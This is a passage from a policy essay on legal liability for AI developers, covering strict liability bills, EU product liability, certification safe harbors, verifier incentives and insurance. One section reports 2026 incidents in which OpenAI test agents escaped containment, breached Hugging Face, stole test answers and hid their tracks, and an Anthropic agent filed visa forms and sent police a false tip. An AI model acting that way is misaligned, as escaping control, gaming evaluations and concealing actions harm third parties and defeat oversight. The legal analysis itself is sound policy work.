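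The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that control a frontier model. A frontier model must work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill applies the compute threshold to the developer, although *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, applies it to the model. Under the bill's wording, a company that has crossed the threshold would seem to be liable for its smaller models too, if they were dangerous enough, while a startup that has stayed below it would be exempt however dangerous its model.

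**Joint liability.** Often one company trains a model and another modifies it. If both meet the bill's definition of a frontier developer, a victim could collect full damages from either, and the two would then split the cost based on how much each contributed to the harm. Cloud hosts, universities, users and businesses that only deploy the model owe nothing under the bill, though other law still applies to them. The bill also voids contracts that make those parties reimburse the developer. Porcaro would instead make the hosting provider and the user jointly liable.

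Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run or alter it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or anything derived from it for five years after publication. Requiring that the harm be foreseeable would bring back some of the disputes that strict liability is supposed to avoid. It's also unclear whether the bill's general rule would still apply after those five years.

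The bill applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm, if any of the harm occurs there, or if people in the state could use the model. If Ohio passed it, a California developer could not avoid it by staying in California.

The bill exempts a model built and used for a single well-defined task in a constrained environment, but the exemption is carelessly drafted. It excludes such a model from the category of "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines, while liability applies to "frontier" models. A court would probably still apply the exemption as evidently intended.

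Even a developer that somehow proved strict limits on what its general AI agent could do would face the same rule as a competitor that had proved nothing. Aguirre's proposal, by contrast, exempts systems that developers can show are safe and controllable. In Shavell's model, developers don't need the exemption as an incentive to verify, because verification leaves them with fewer accidents to pay for. But the thresholds weaken that incentive. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would pay nothing for an accident that destroyed $900 million of property, so preventing such accidents through verification would save it money only if other law made it pay.

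Product liability could cover some of these smaller harms. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would classify frontier models as products and list factors for judging whether one is defective. Some courts may treat AI systems as products without such a law. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create similar liability nationally, covering defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Under all of these, a victim generally has to show that something was wrong with the product, which she wouldn't have to do under the ARCH Act.

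### Defective software in the European Union

The EU has chosen product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, whereas lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive did. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under both directives, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

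The worker with the broken leg could sue the robot's manufacturer under this rule. She would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. In several situations the court must presume the defect unless the company disproves it:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, such as the trial records behind its miss rate.
- She shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
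- The robot obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that a victim still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or the causal link to her harm, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. These presumptions matter a good deal for AI because the company nearly always holds the records a victim needs.

Under the state-of-the-art defense, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at the time of sale, or later while the product was still under its control. The robot's maker could hardly use this defense, because a few photographs of kneeling people would have revealed the fault. Since the defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, regardless of what the manufacturer knew, a good verification tool weakens it for every manufacturer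 whose product the tool could have checked, including those that never bought the tool. The directive therefore rewards verification indirectly, without mentioning it.

For large general models the defense is much more useful, since nobody has a tool that could find most of their faults in advance. A developer that has published reports about a kind of misbehavior can't easily call it undiscoverable, but it could still make that claim about behavior nobody had seen before, which is the kind of failure that worries safety researchers most. Member states may remove the defense for particular product categories if they can show that the public interest requires it, so a government could remove it for highly autonomous AI.

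The directive also leaves out a great deal of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and data loss. They can't claim for property used only for business or data used for professional purposes. The directive also doesn't cover free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

The European Commission had intended a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining claims. Its 2022 proposal kept fault as the basis of liability but would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and to link a defendant's fault to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. In October 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members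 of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Brando Benifei, now saw gaps in the law. The legislators were reacting to a series of accidents during companies' tests of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on security tasks left their confined environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took answers to the kind of test they were taking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved and that they tried to cover their tracks. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible, and Hugging Face had called the FBI by then. By late July, at least four breaches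 were known.

Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, notes that neither had much effect, because the forms were incomplete and the police system treated the tip as spam.

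These accidents happened before any sale or license, so they are a useful test of when a liability rule begins to apply. The main US hacking law would be hard to use because it requires intent, and when an agent acts on its own, there may be no human who intended what it did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

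An ordinary negligence claim looks stronger than that warning suggests, at least for the July breach. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had considered a similar case, in which a model under evaluation writes a computer worm that escapes the test environment, and thought it plausible that the developer would be liable. Porcaro describes OpenAI's test as having few safeguards, so Hugging Face might well be able to show carelessness. Negligence would be harder to prove against a developer whose containment matched that of other developers but still failed.

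The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities also applies more naturally to testing an AI model than to selling one. The developer still controls the model during a test, so the usual reluctance to pursue a manufacturer after a sale doesn't arise. But the doctrine still requires physical harm, so it would not cover a model that only stole test answers.

The ARCH Act covers development and training, so it would not matter that the system had not been sold. But nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the losses were far below $1 billion, so Hugging Face would get nothing. It would also get nothing under the EU directive, because OpenAI had not placed the tested system on the market and Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim anyway.

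A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, comes closest to covering the breach. Weil (2025), who helped design the bill, explains it in *The Case for AI Liability*. The plaintiff must prove that the AI's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer is then liable, even if the plaintiff can't name a precaution that it failed to take. For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court may infer from the AI's conduct whatever it would infer from a person's. Weil's example is a user who asks an agent to start an internet business and unknowingly sets off a campaign of identity theft. The Hugging Face breach involved no customer, and a human who did the same would plainly have committed a tort. It is unclear whether the clause about users would apply when the developer is itself the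 user.

Congress is considering both fault-based and strict liability for AI developers. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy combines a fault standard with criminal penalties. It would make developers liable for an agent's hacking if they knew or should have known that it could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

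Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could block a state from passing the ARCH Act and leave developers under a fault standard. In the numerical example, they would again compare 10 with 40, unless the commerce secretary decided that reasonable steps included verification.

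The July breach was also a failure of containment, which engineers are more likely to be able to verify than the agent itself. Developers would have a reason to pay for that verification if liability covered testing, but not if it began at the sale. Someone would still have to bring a claim. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted companies to be accountable for such mistakes but said he would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

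### Proving which system did it

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim must still prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to steal a woman's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Even if she does, several companies may have contributed to the theft, including the model's developer, a firm that fine-tuned it and the service that ran it.

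How much this matters depends on how often victims can't trace the harm to the company. Suppose the company in the numerical example pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes. Testing then costs it 10 + 50q and verification costs 40 + 5q, so it verifies only if q is above two-thirds. If half of the harm goes untraced, the company tests under strict liability, as it would under negligence.

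The 2026 incidents suggest that tracing an agent's actions often depends on its developer. Anthropic discovered its agent's visa applications and police tip months later, while reviewing old logs, and the agencies learned of them only from Anthropic. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that under negligence a company may avoid studying its own risks, because the records could help plaintiffs prove carelessness, and they suggest strict liability as one remedy. Strict liability would remove that reason to avoid risk studies, since carelessness would no longer be at issue. But companies would still have a reason to keep poor logs of what their agents did, if anything a stronger one, because victims use those logs to prove causation.

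Strict liability needs a duty to keep records and disclose them. The EU directive partly meets this need, because a company that withholds relevant evidence faces a presumption of defect. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House ordered frontier developers to report known incidents immediately and help repair any damage. The ARCH Act lacks both a logging duty and a presumption of causation. The Future of Life Institute, which drafted the bill, argues that victims can't prove what they can't see, but the bill applies that argument only to negligence and defects. The omission may matter less for a disaster that kills hundreds of people than for a stolen password, because investigators would study the disaster closely.

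### Whether liability discourages innovation

The objection that strict liability discourages useful AI development can be right in theory. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI development benefits many people who never pay for it. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm its products cause but receive only part of the benefit, so it might abandon products worth having.

In the earlier example, strict liability leads the company to drop a system that earns it $30 million a year, because verification and the remaining harm would cost $45 million. If the system also gives other people $40 million of benefits that the company can't charge for, its total value is $70 million, and society would be $25 million better off with a verified version than with no system. Strict liability is then the worse rule, because under negligence the company would keep running the version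 it had only tested, and society would still be $10 million better off. If the outside benefits are below $30 million, negligence keeps a system running that does more harm than good.

Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers and their customers will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm. Higher prices would let a developer recover some of the benefits to its customers, though not the benefits to everyone else. He adds that a slowdown would be desirable if expected damages grew large enough to rival the benefits.

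*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturing firms that faced different liability costs. At low to moderate levels, higher costs went with more research, and at the sample average liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels, the effect turned negative. The increase plausibly came from firms redesigning their products in response to lawsuits, which is what advocates of verification want. But the study covers ordinary manufactured goods and insurable accidents, so it is weak evidence about the level at which liability would start to reduce research on AI.

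In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found a case where liability risk was high enough to discourage innovation. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had ever earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patenting of implants then fell by about 36% relative to other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of new polymers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers of implant materials from most claims.

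This raises a concern about the ARCH Act, which concentrates liability on the supplier of a general-purpose input and exempts the businesses that build on it. A developer might refuse to let hospitals or power companies use its model, since the fees would be small compared with the possible damages. Kahn mentions the related concerns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and lead AI companies to compete with their customers. A developer that already bears the risk of a medical product may prefer to sell the product itself.

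The comparison has limits. Leaving the implant market cost DuPont almost nothing because implants were a trivial share of its sales, whereas selling access to models is a large part of what AI developers do. DuPont also had no practical way to make a badly designed jaw implant safer, while a model's developer can change the model. The ARCH Act applies only to catastrophes, so a developer would not face a suit under it for every faulty product built on its model. I expect the bill would discourage some uses in critical infrastructure and the release of the most capable open models, but have little effect on most commercial AI.

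### What strict liability leaves out

Weil accepts that nobody could sue over some harms, such as AI-generated misinformation in an election, and that liability works badly when the chain of causation is long and complicated. For example, if one developer publishes research that lets others catch up, and a rival then rushes out a dangerous model, the victims could sue only the rival. Some disasters would also do more damage than any developer could pay for.

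Other harm may have no suitable defendant. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by three Harvard researchers that borrows from medieval English animal law. It treats a risky system with an accountable owner like a dangerous dog, whose owner pays for the harm, and a risky system that nobody controls like a wolf, which medieval people simply tried to get rid of. Future agents might earn their own money and create further agents, until no court could connect the harm to a solvent company. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) likewise argues that corporate liability doesn't reach agents without an owner. The ARCH Act would cover some of these agents, because it makes the original developer liable however autonomously the model acts, but only if the developer is large enough and the harm is catastrophic.

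Some critics would keep liability based on fault but reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer has to show that it was careful. They point out that airlines already face such a rule for accidents, and they think legislators are more likely to accept it. Reversing the burden would help victims who can't see inside the company, but it would do little to encourage verification. A developer could meet the burden by showing that it had tested its system as thoroughly as everyone else, and testing would still be $30 million cheaper than verification. The critics also suggest that legislators set very high duties of care. This would change the cost comparison if those duties included verification, but an official would then have to decide what counts as verified, which plain strict liability leaves to the developer.

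## Reduced liability for verified systems

The ARCH Act applies the same rule to verified and unverified AI agents. A legislature that wanted to reward verification could add a safe harbor that reduces liability for firms whose systems have passed a check. Legislators would have to specify which checks qualify, and developers would have a reason to look for the cheapest one.

### Forms of relief

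In the earlier example, testing costs the company $10 million a year and leaves $50 million of expected harm, while verification costs $40 million and leaves $5 million. Suppose the company is strictly liable unless it verifies. The table shows what a verified system would cost the company under each form of relief.

| Rule for a verified system | What a victim has to prove | Company's cost, $ million a year | Expected harm left with victims, $ million a year |
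|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with the certificate admissible as evidence | The system caused the harm | 45 | 0 |
| Strict liability, with damages capped at $1 billion | The system caused the harm | 41 | 4 |
| Return to negligence | The company was also careless | 40 | 5 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The company was also careless, although the court starts by assuming it was not | 40 | 5 |
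| Immunity | Nothing she proves will help, except perhaps that the company intended the harm | 40 | 5 |

A certificate that counts only as evidence of a company's care can help the company under a negligence rule. It helps very little under strict liability, because liability there doesn't depend on how careful the company was.

The figures in the last three rows are equal only if the company stays careful after it is certified. Suppose $4 million of the $40 million pays for monitoring the system in use, and that without monitoring the annual chance of the accident rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Under negligence, the company keeps monitoring, because otherwise it would pay $36 million for safety and $20 million in expected damages, instead of $40 million. Under immunity, it can stop monitoring and save the $4 million, while victims bear another $15 million of expected harm. A return to negligence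 is therefore a much safer reward than immunity, though both are worth the same to a careful company.

### Aguirre's safe harbors

An appendix to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* contains the best-developed proposal of this kind. Developers would be strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply if a system lacked any of the three because it was passive (able to do little without direct human control), narrow (limited to a small, fixed set of tasks) or weak (below expert level at its intended tasks). It would also apply to a system with all three properties if the developer could show that the system was safe, secure and controllable, through either a proof or a risk analysis that found negligible expected harm. The developer would write a safety case, and an agency or an auditor accredited by the agency would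 have to approve it.

Under this scheme, a developer can avoid strict liability by dropping one of the properties, without verifying anything. Aguirre intends this, because he wants companies to build tools rather than general agents. But the warehouse robot that broke a worker's leg is narrow, so its maker would stay under negligence and gain nothing from verifying it. The scheme rewards verification only for highly capable general agents, which engineers are furthest from being able to guarantee. For now, then, it would mainly push companies toward narrower or more closely supervised products. That may well be worth doing, but people would dispute which systems count as "passive". For example, a developer could have its agent ask a person to click "approve" before each step and claim that a human was in control.

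### What the reward is worth

In the base example, a strictly liable company already verifies, so relief isn't needed. If the law returns verified systems to a negligence standard, the company's cost with verification falls from $45 million to $40 million, and its cost without verification stays at $60 million. It makes the same choice, but strangers now bear $5 million of expected harm.

Liability relief changes a company's decision about verification only in close cases. Without relief, the company verifies only if victims can trace at least two-thirds of the harm, and relief lowers that threshold to 60%. Relief also lowers the threshold for the annual chance of an accident that executives expect from a system they have only tested, from 0.7% to 0.6%.

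Relief can also make a company spend too much on verification. If verification cost $58 million, a strictly liable company would face a total cost of $63 million if it verified and $60 million if it only tested. It would only test, which is also the cheaper choice for society. With relief, verifying would cost the company $58 million in total, so it would verify, even though the combined cost of safety and harm would be $3 million higher.

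Weak certificates are a more serious problem. Suppose the company could spend $12 million on testing and an audit of its procedures, which would reduce the chance of the accident only from 1% to 0.9%. Under plain strict liability, the audited system would cost it $57 million, so it would choose real verification, which would cost it $45 million. If the audit qualifies for relief, the company pays $12 million and victims bear $45 million of expected harm. The relief is worth as much as the expected harm the company no longer pays for, so it is worth the most for certificates that reduce risk the least.

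A safe harbor can still be worthwhile. The example assumes that a company doesn't mind a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion bill, but most would mind a great deal. Relief can also keep a useful product on the market. A verified system that earned $42 million a year before safety costs would lose money under strict liability and make $2 million with relief. If it also gave other people benefits worth more than $3 million a year that the company couldn't charge for, society would be better off keeping it.

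All of this depends on the company otherwise facing strict liability. Where courts apply negligence and accept ordinary testing as reasonable care, the company already pays only $10 million, so there is little liability left to remove. California tried to offer a safe harbor in that situation.

### California's SB 813

California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies, which the bill later called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury and property damage, except where the defendant had acted intentionally. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, sponsored the bill. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents protection from lawsuits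 as one possible incentive for companies to join a voluntary scheme.

Legislative staff objected to the defense. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, described the protection as near total immunity for businesses and users as well as developers. In its example, a company puts a certified driving system in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Her family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff also argued that businesses would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional, and that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards.

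McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This gave developers very little protection, because a victim suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The bill then stalled when the committee held it on 23 May (BillTrack50, 2025).

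McNerney probably dropped the protection because it drew opposition and won no support. Consumer lawyers and child-safety groups opposed it, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, which had been expected to support it. The two business groups objected to the vague standards and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. In October 2025 Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, told Axios that the next version would change the type of legal protection (*Bill spotlight*, 2025). By January 2026 the bill's provisions no longer included the protection. TechNet then complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

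For much of 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standards, a legal minimum and an advanced one. The legislature removed the commission and the standards on 24 August. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what was left on 9 September, along with AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor becomes an independent verification organization (IVO). Companies don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An assembly committee added an early version of this clause in July. The law creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard.

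The clause may change little, since courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard. Consumer lawyers made this point against the original defense. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that includes OpenAI and Microsoft, argued in its opposition letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), that companies would buy audits defensively, in case a jury asked why they had none. It also complained that the bill gave courts no procedure for deciding which standards count as "identified". If companies do buy audits for this reason, the law will encourage verification, but probably the cheapest kind, because the audits it defines examine a company's internal controls and processes.

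### Other American laws on AI verifiers

Virginia has only ordered a study. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a law in April 2026 directing a legislative commission to evaluate a framework for IVOs, according to Fathom (2026). The study was due on 1 November 2026. Connecticut's SB 5 provides for a pilot program, and Ohio legislators have proposed IVOs in HB 628. TechNet cited both as evidence that developers would face conflicting ideas of best practice across states.

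In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would report on whether the developer has complied with the bill, including the safety framework that the developer must write, and would get access to whatever materials it reasonably needs. Passing the audit would not protect a developer from lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. In July it was awaiting action by Governor JB Pritzker, who had signaled that he would sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

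The most ambitious American proposal is the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license IVOs. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of such spending would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own published safety framework.

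The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and practices are good enough. The bill would require a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. This standard does not guarantee any limit on the probability of harm, so an IVO that expected enormous benefits from a model could approve it despite a substantial chance of disaster.

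The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found a problem, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then say whether it considered that response adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before that point.

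The bill would limit the verifier's liability but give the developer no protection. A licensed IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill probably protects IVOs because small firms could not insure themselves against such a catastrophe and so would not apply for a license without protection.

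The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new audit, disclosure and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks, so it could displace the Illinois audits. It would leave generally applicable state law in place, including ordinary negligence law. A state could probably still offer its own safe harbor, because the offer wouldn't oblige developers to do anything.

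LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models, after the breach at Hugging Face. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

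### Medical devices

For medical devices, American law already ties protection from lawsuits to the depth of official review. The riskiest new devices need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines evidence that the device is safe and effective. Many other devices need only clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court has put the average review at about 1,200 hours for premarket approval and about 20 hours for clearance.

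In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued the manufacturer of her pacemaker after it failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker, but the Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed. The Court reasoned that clearance had established only that the device was equivalent to older ones, and that the FDA had never required it to have any particular design for safety reasons.

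*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite outcome. A balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open a patient's artery. This device had premarket approval, and the Court held that a federal statute barred the patient's claims. The statute forbids states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from the federal ones, and the Court treated a verdict under state law as such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design.

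An AI developer should get liability relief for a check only if it tests whether the system is safe. An audit of whether a developer followed its own framework doesn't test this, and neither does device clearance, so the audit should bring no relief. An IVO's assessment under the FRONTIER Act comes closer to premarket approval, but it examines the developer's practices as a whole, and the developer chooses and pays the examiner. Of the grades of evidence described earlier, the closest equivalent to premarket approval would be a probability bound that an official has reviewed together with its world model.

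A study of medical devices by the economist Parker Rogers offers some evidence on how such protection affects safety. Rogers compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a less demanding category with similar types that it had not. Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not measurably increase after the change, and for some types the rate of adverse events fell. Rogers suggests that companies paid more attention to safety because they were more exposed to lawsuits. The study can't isolate the effect of liability, because the level of scrutiny changed along with the exposure to lawsuits and the FDA presumably relaxed its rules for devices it already thought fairly safe. It still counts against the idea that a government review makes lawsuits unnecessary.

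### Anti-terrorism technology

After the September 11 attacks, companies worried that a single missed bomb could bankrupt the maker of a screening machine. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which offers two levels of protection. A company whose technology receives "designation" from the Department of Homeland Security is liable for no more than the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and it owes no punitive damages. "Certification" requires a further review of whether the technology works as intended and is safe to use. It gives the company a defense that a victim can overcome only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the company told the department.

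The law has hardly been tested. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a concert. The hotel's owner, MGM, argued that the law protected it because the concert's security company had a certification. MGM then settled with the victims for $800 million, so no court decided the question. The case is poor evidence about how the protection affects safety, but it suggests that companies will try to extend a certificate's protection to businesses that never applied for one.

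Reduced liability is also easier to justify under the SAFETY Act than for AI. The Act's protection applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, so the manufacturer of a screening machine that electrocutes its operator is still subject to ordinary law. The harm in the covered claims comes mainly from someone other than the protected company. With an autonomous system, the product itself usually does the harm, and its developer is best placed to prevent it. A similar law for AI would therefore weaken a more useful incentive to prevent harm. It might suit a narrower purpose, such as protecting a developer when a criminal misuses its verified system in a way that the specification expressly excluded.

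### Who chooses and pays the verifier

A developer that can choose among several verifiers has a reason to pick a lenient one, and the reason is much stronger when the certificate reduces its liability. California's law lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses but prohibits any payment that depends on the result. A verifier can still expect that a company it fails will hire a different one next year.

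Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, argues that competition will make verifiers better, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or more expensive. This explains why companies would prefer a fast, cheap verifier, but not why they would prefer a strict one. To keep verifiers strict, King relies on the government's power to revoke their licenses. The bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's license if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is a real threat, but disasters are rare, and a lenient verifier might go for years without one.

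A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better answer. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution.

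A legislature could copy this for AI by having an agency collect fees from developers, assign each one a verifier with the right expertise and send a second team to repeat part of the work. Anthropic has proposed something similar, with pooled funding for evaluators as one option. An AI assessment is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because two competent teams may disagree about a safety case. Repeating it is much easier if the certificate is based on a machine-checked proof or a stated number of trials, which is another reason to reserve liability relief for those grades of evidence.

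Verifiers also have to be competent. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for an IVO and does not require anyone to validate the IVO's methods. The state can still add such conditions before 2028. A poor IVO would mislead customers and perhaps a jury even without liability relief, but with relief it would also leave injured people without compensation.

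### Certificates that no longer match the system

Developers change their models far more often than verifiers can fully reassess them. The original version of SB 813 protected a company if its system was certified when the injury occurred, even if the certifier was already withdrawing the certificate. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute gave the example of a certified drone that accidentally brings down an airliner. The drone's developer would have been protected even if the attorney general was already taking action against the body that certified it.

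A medical device can differ greatly from the version that regulators examined most closely, because manufacturers can get changes approved through supplements to an earlier application. The FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, through such a supplement. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires were prone to fracture. When patients sued, a federal court dismissed their claims based on *Riegel*.

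The SAFETY Act is stricter about changes. Under its regulations, a designation normally ends automatically if the company significantly changes the technology without approval. For AI, liability relief could end when a change to the system invalidates the evidence that justified the relief. The FRONTIER Act would also require an IVO to keep watching after a favorable finding, and to tell the government and the developer within seven days of concluding that the finding no longer held.

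A certificate can also become misleading even if nobody changes the system. The robot's maker might learn from a customer that its detector misses people who are kneeling, months before a verifier hears about it. Relief should therefore depend on what the developer knows as well as whether the verifier has withdrawn the certificate. A statute could end relief from the day the developer learned of a serious fault, unless it promptly reported the fault and stopped or restricted the system. The worker with the broken leg could then rely on strict liability again, but she would need the company's records to prove when it learned of the fault.

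## Harm larger than the developer can pay

Strict liability led the company in the base example to verify its system because it expected to pay for the whole $5 billion accident. Suppose it has only $2 billion to lose. With testing, a 1% annual chance of losing $2 billion costs it an expected $20 million a year. With verification, the chance is 0.1% and the expected cost is $2 million. Including the cost of the work itself, testing comes to $30 million and verification to $42 million, so the company tests. If the accident happens, it cannot pay $3 billion of what the court awards the victims.

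Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages a court could award. With these figures, a company verifies only if it has more than about $3.3 billion at stake. Poor tracing raises this threshold. A company with $4 billion would verify if victims could trace every accident to it, but not if one in five went untraced.

The company also has no financial reason to keep an accident from getting worse once the damages would bankrupt it, because, as Weil points out, further harm costs it nothing. A rich company could put itself in the same position by running the system through a subsidiary with few assets, if courts treated the two companies as legally separate.

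The larger the accident, the more AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses a benchmark of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid that much, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived, but only by persuading investors to put in more money just after a disaster. Both have grown a great deal since. An accident could cause far more than $20 billion in harm, and no company could pay for one that killed a million people.

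### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require the company to carry insurance for the full $5 billion in order to run its system. A fair premium equals the expected payout, which is $50 million a year for the tested system and $5 million for the verified one. The company's total cost is again $60 million with testing and $45 million with verification, so it verifies. The company wouldn't buy this much cover voluntarily, because $3 billion of it pays for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

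A smaller policy can also be enough, provided it pays first and the company's own $2 billion stays at risk after that.

| Compulsory cover | Company's cost if it tests, $ million a year | Company's cost if it verifies, $ million a year | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 42 | Test |
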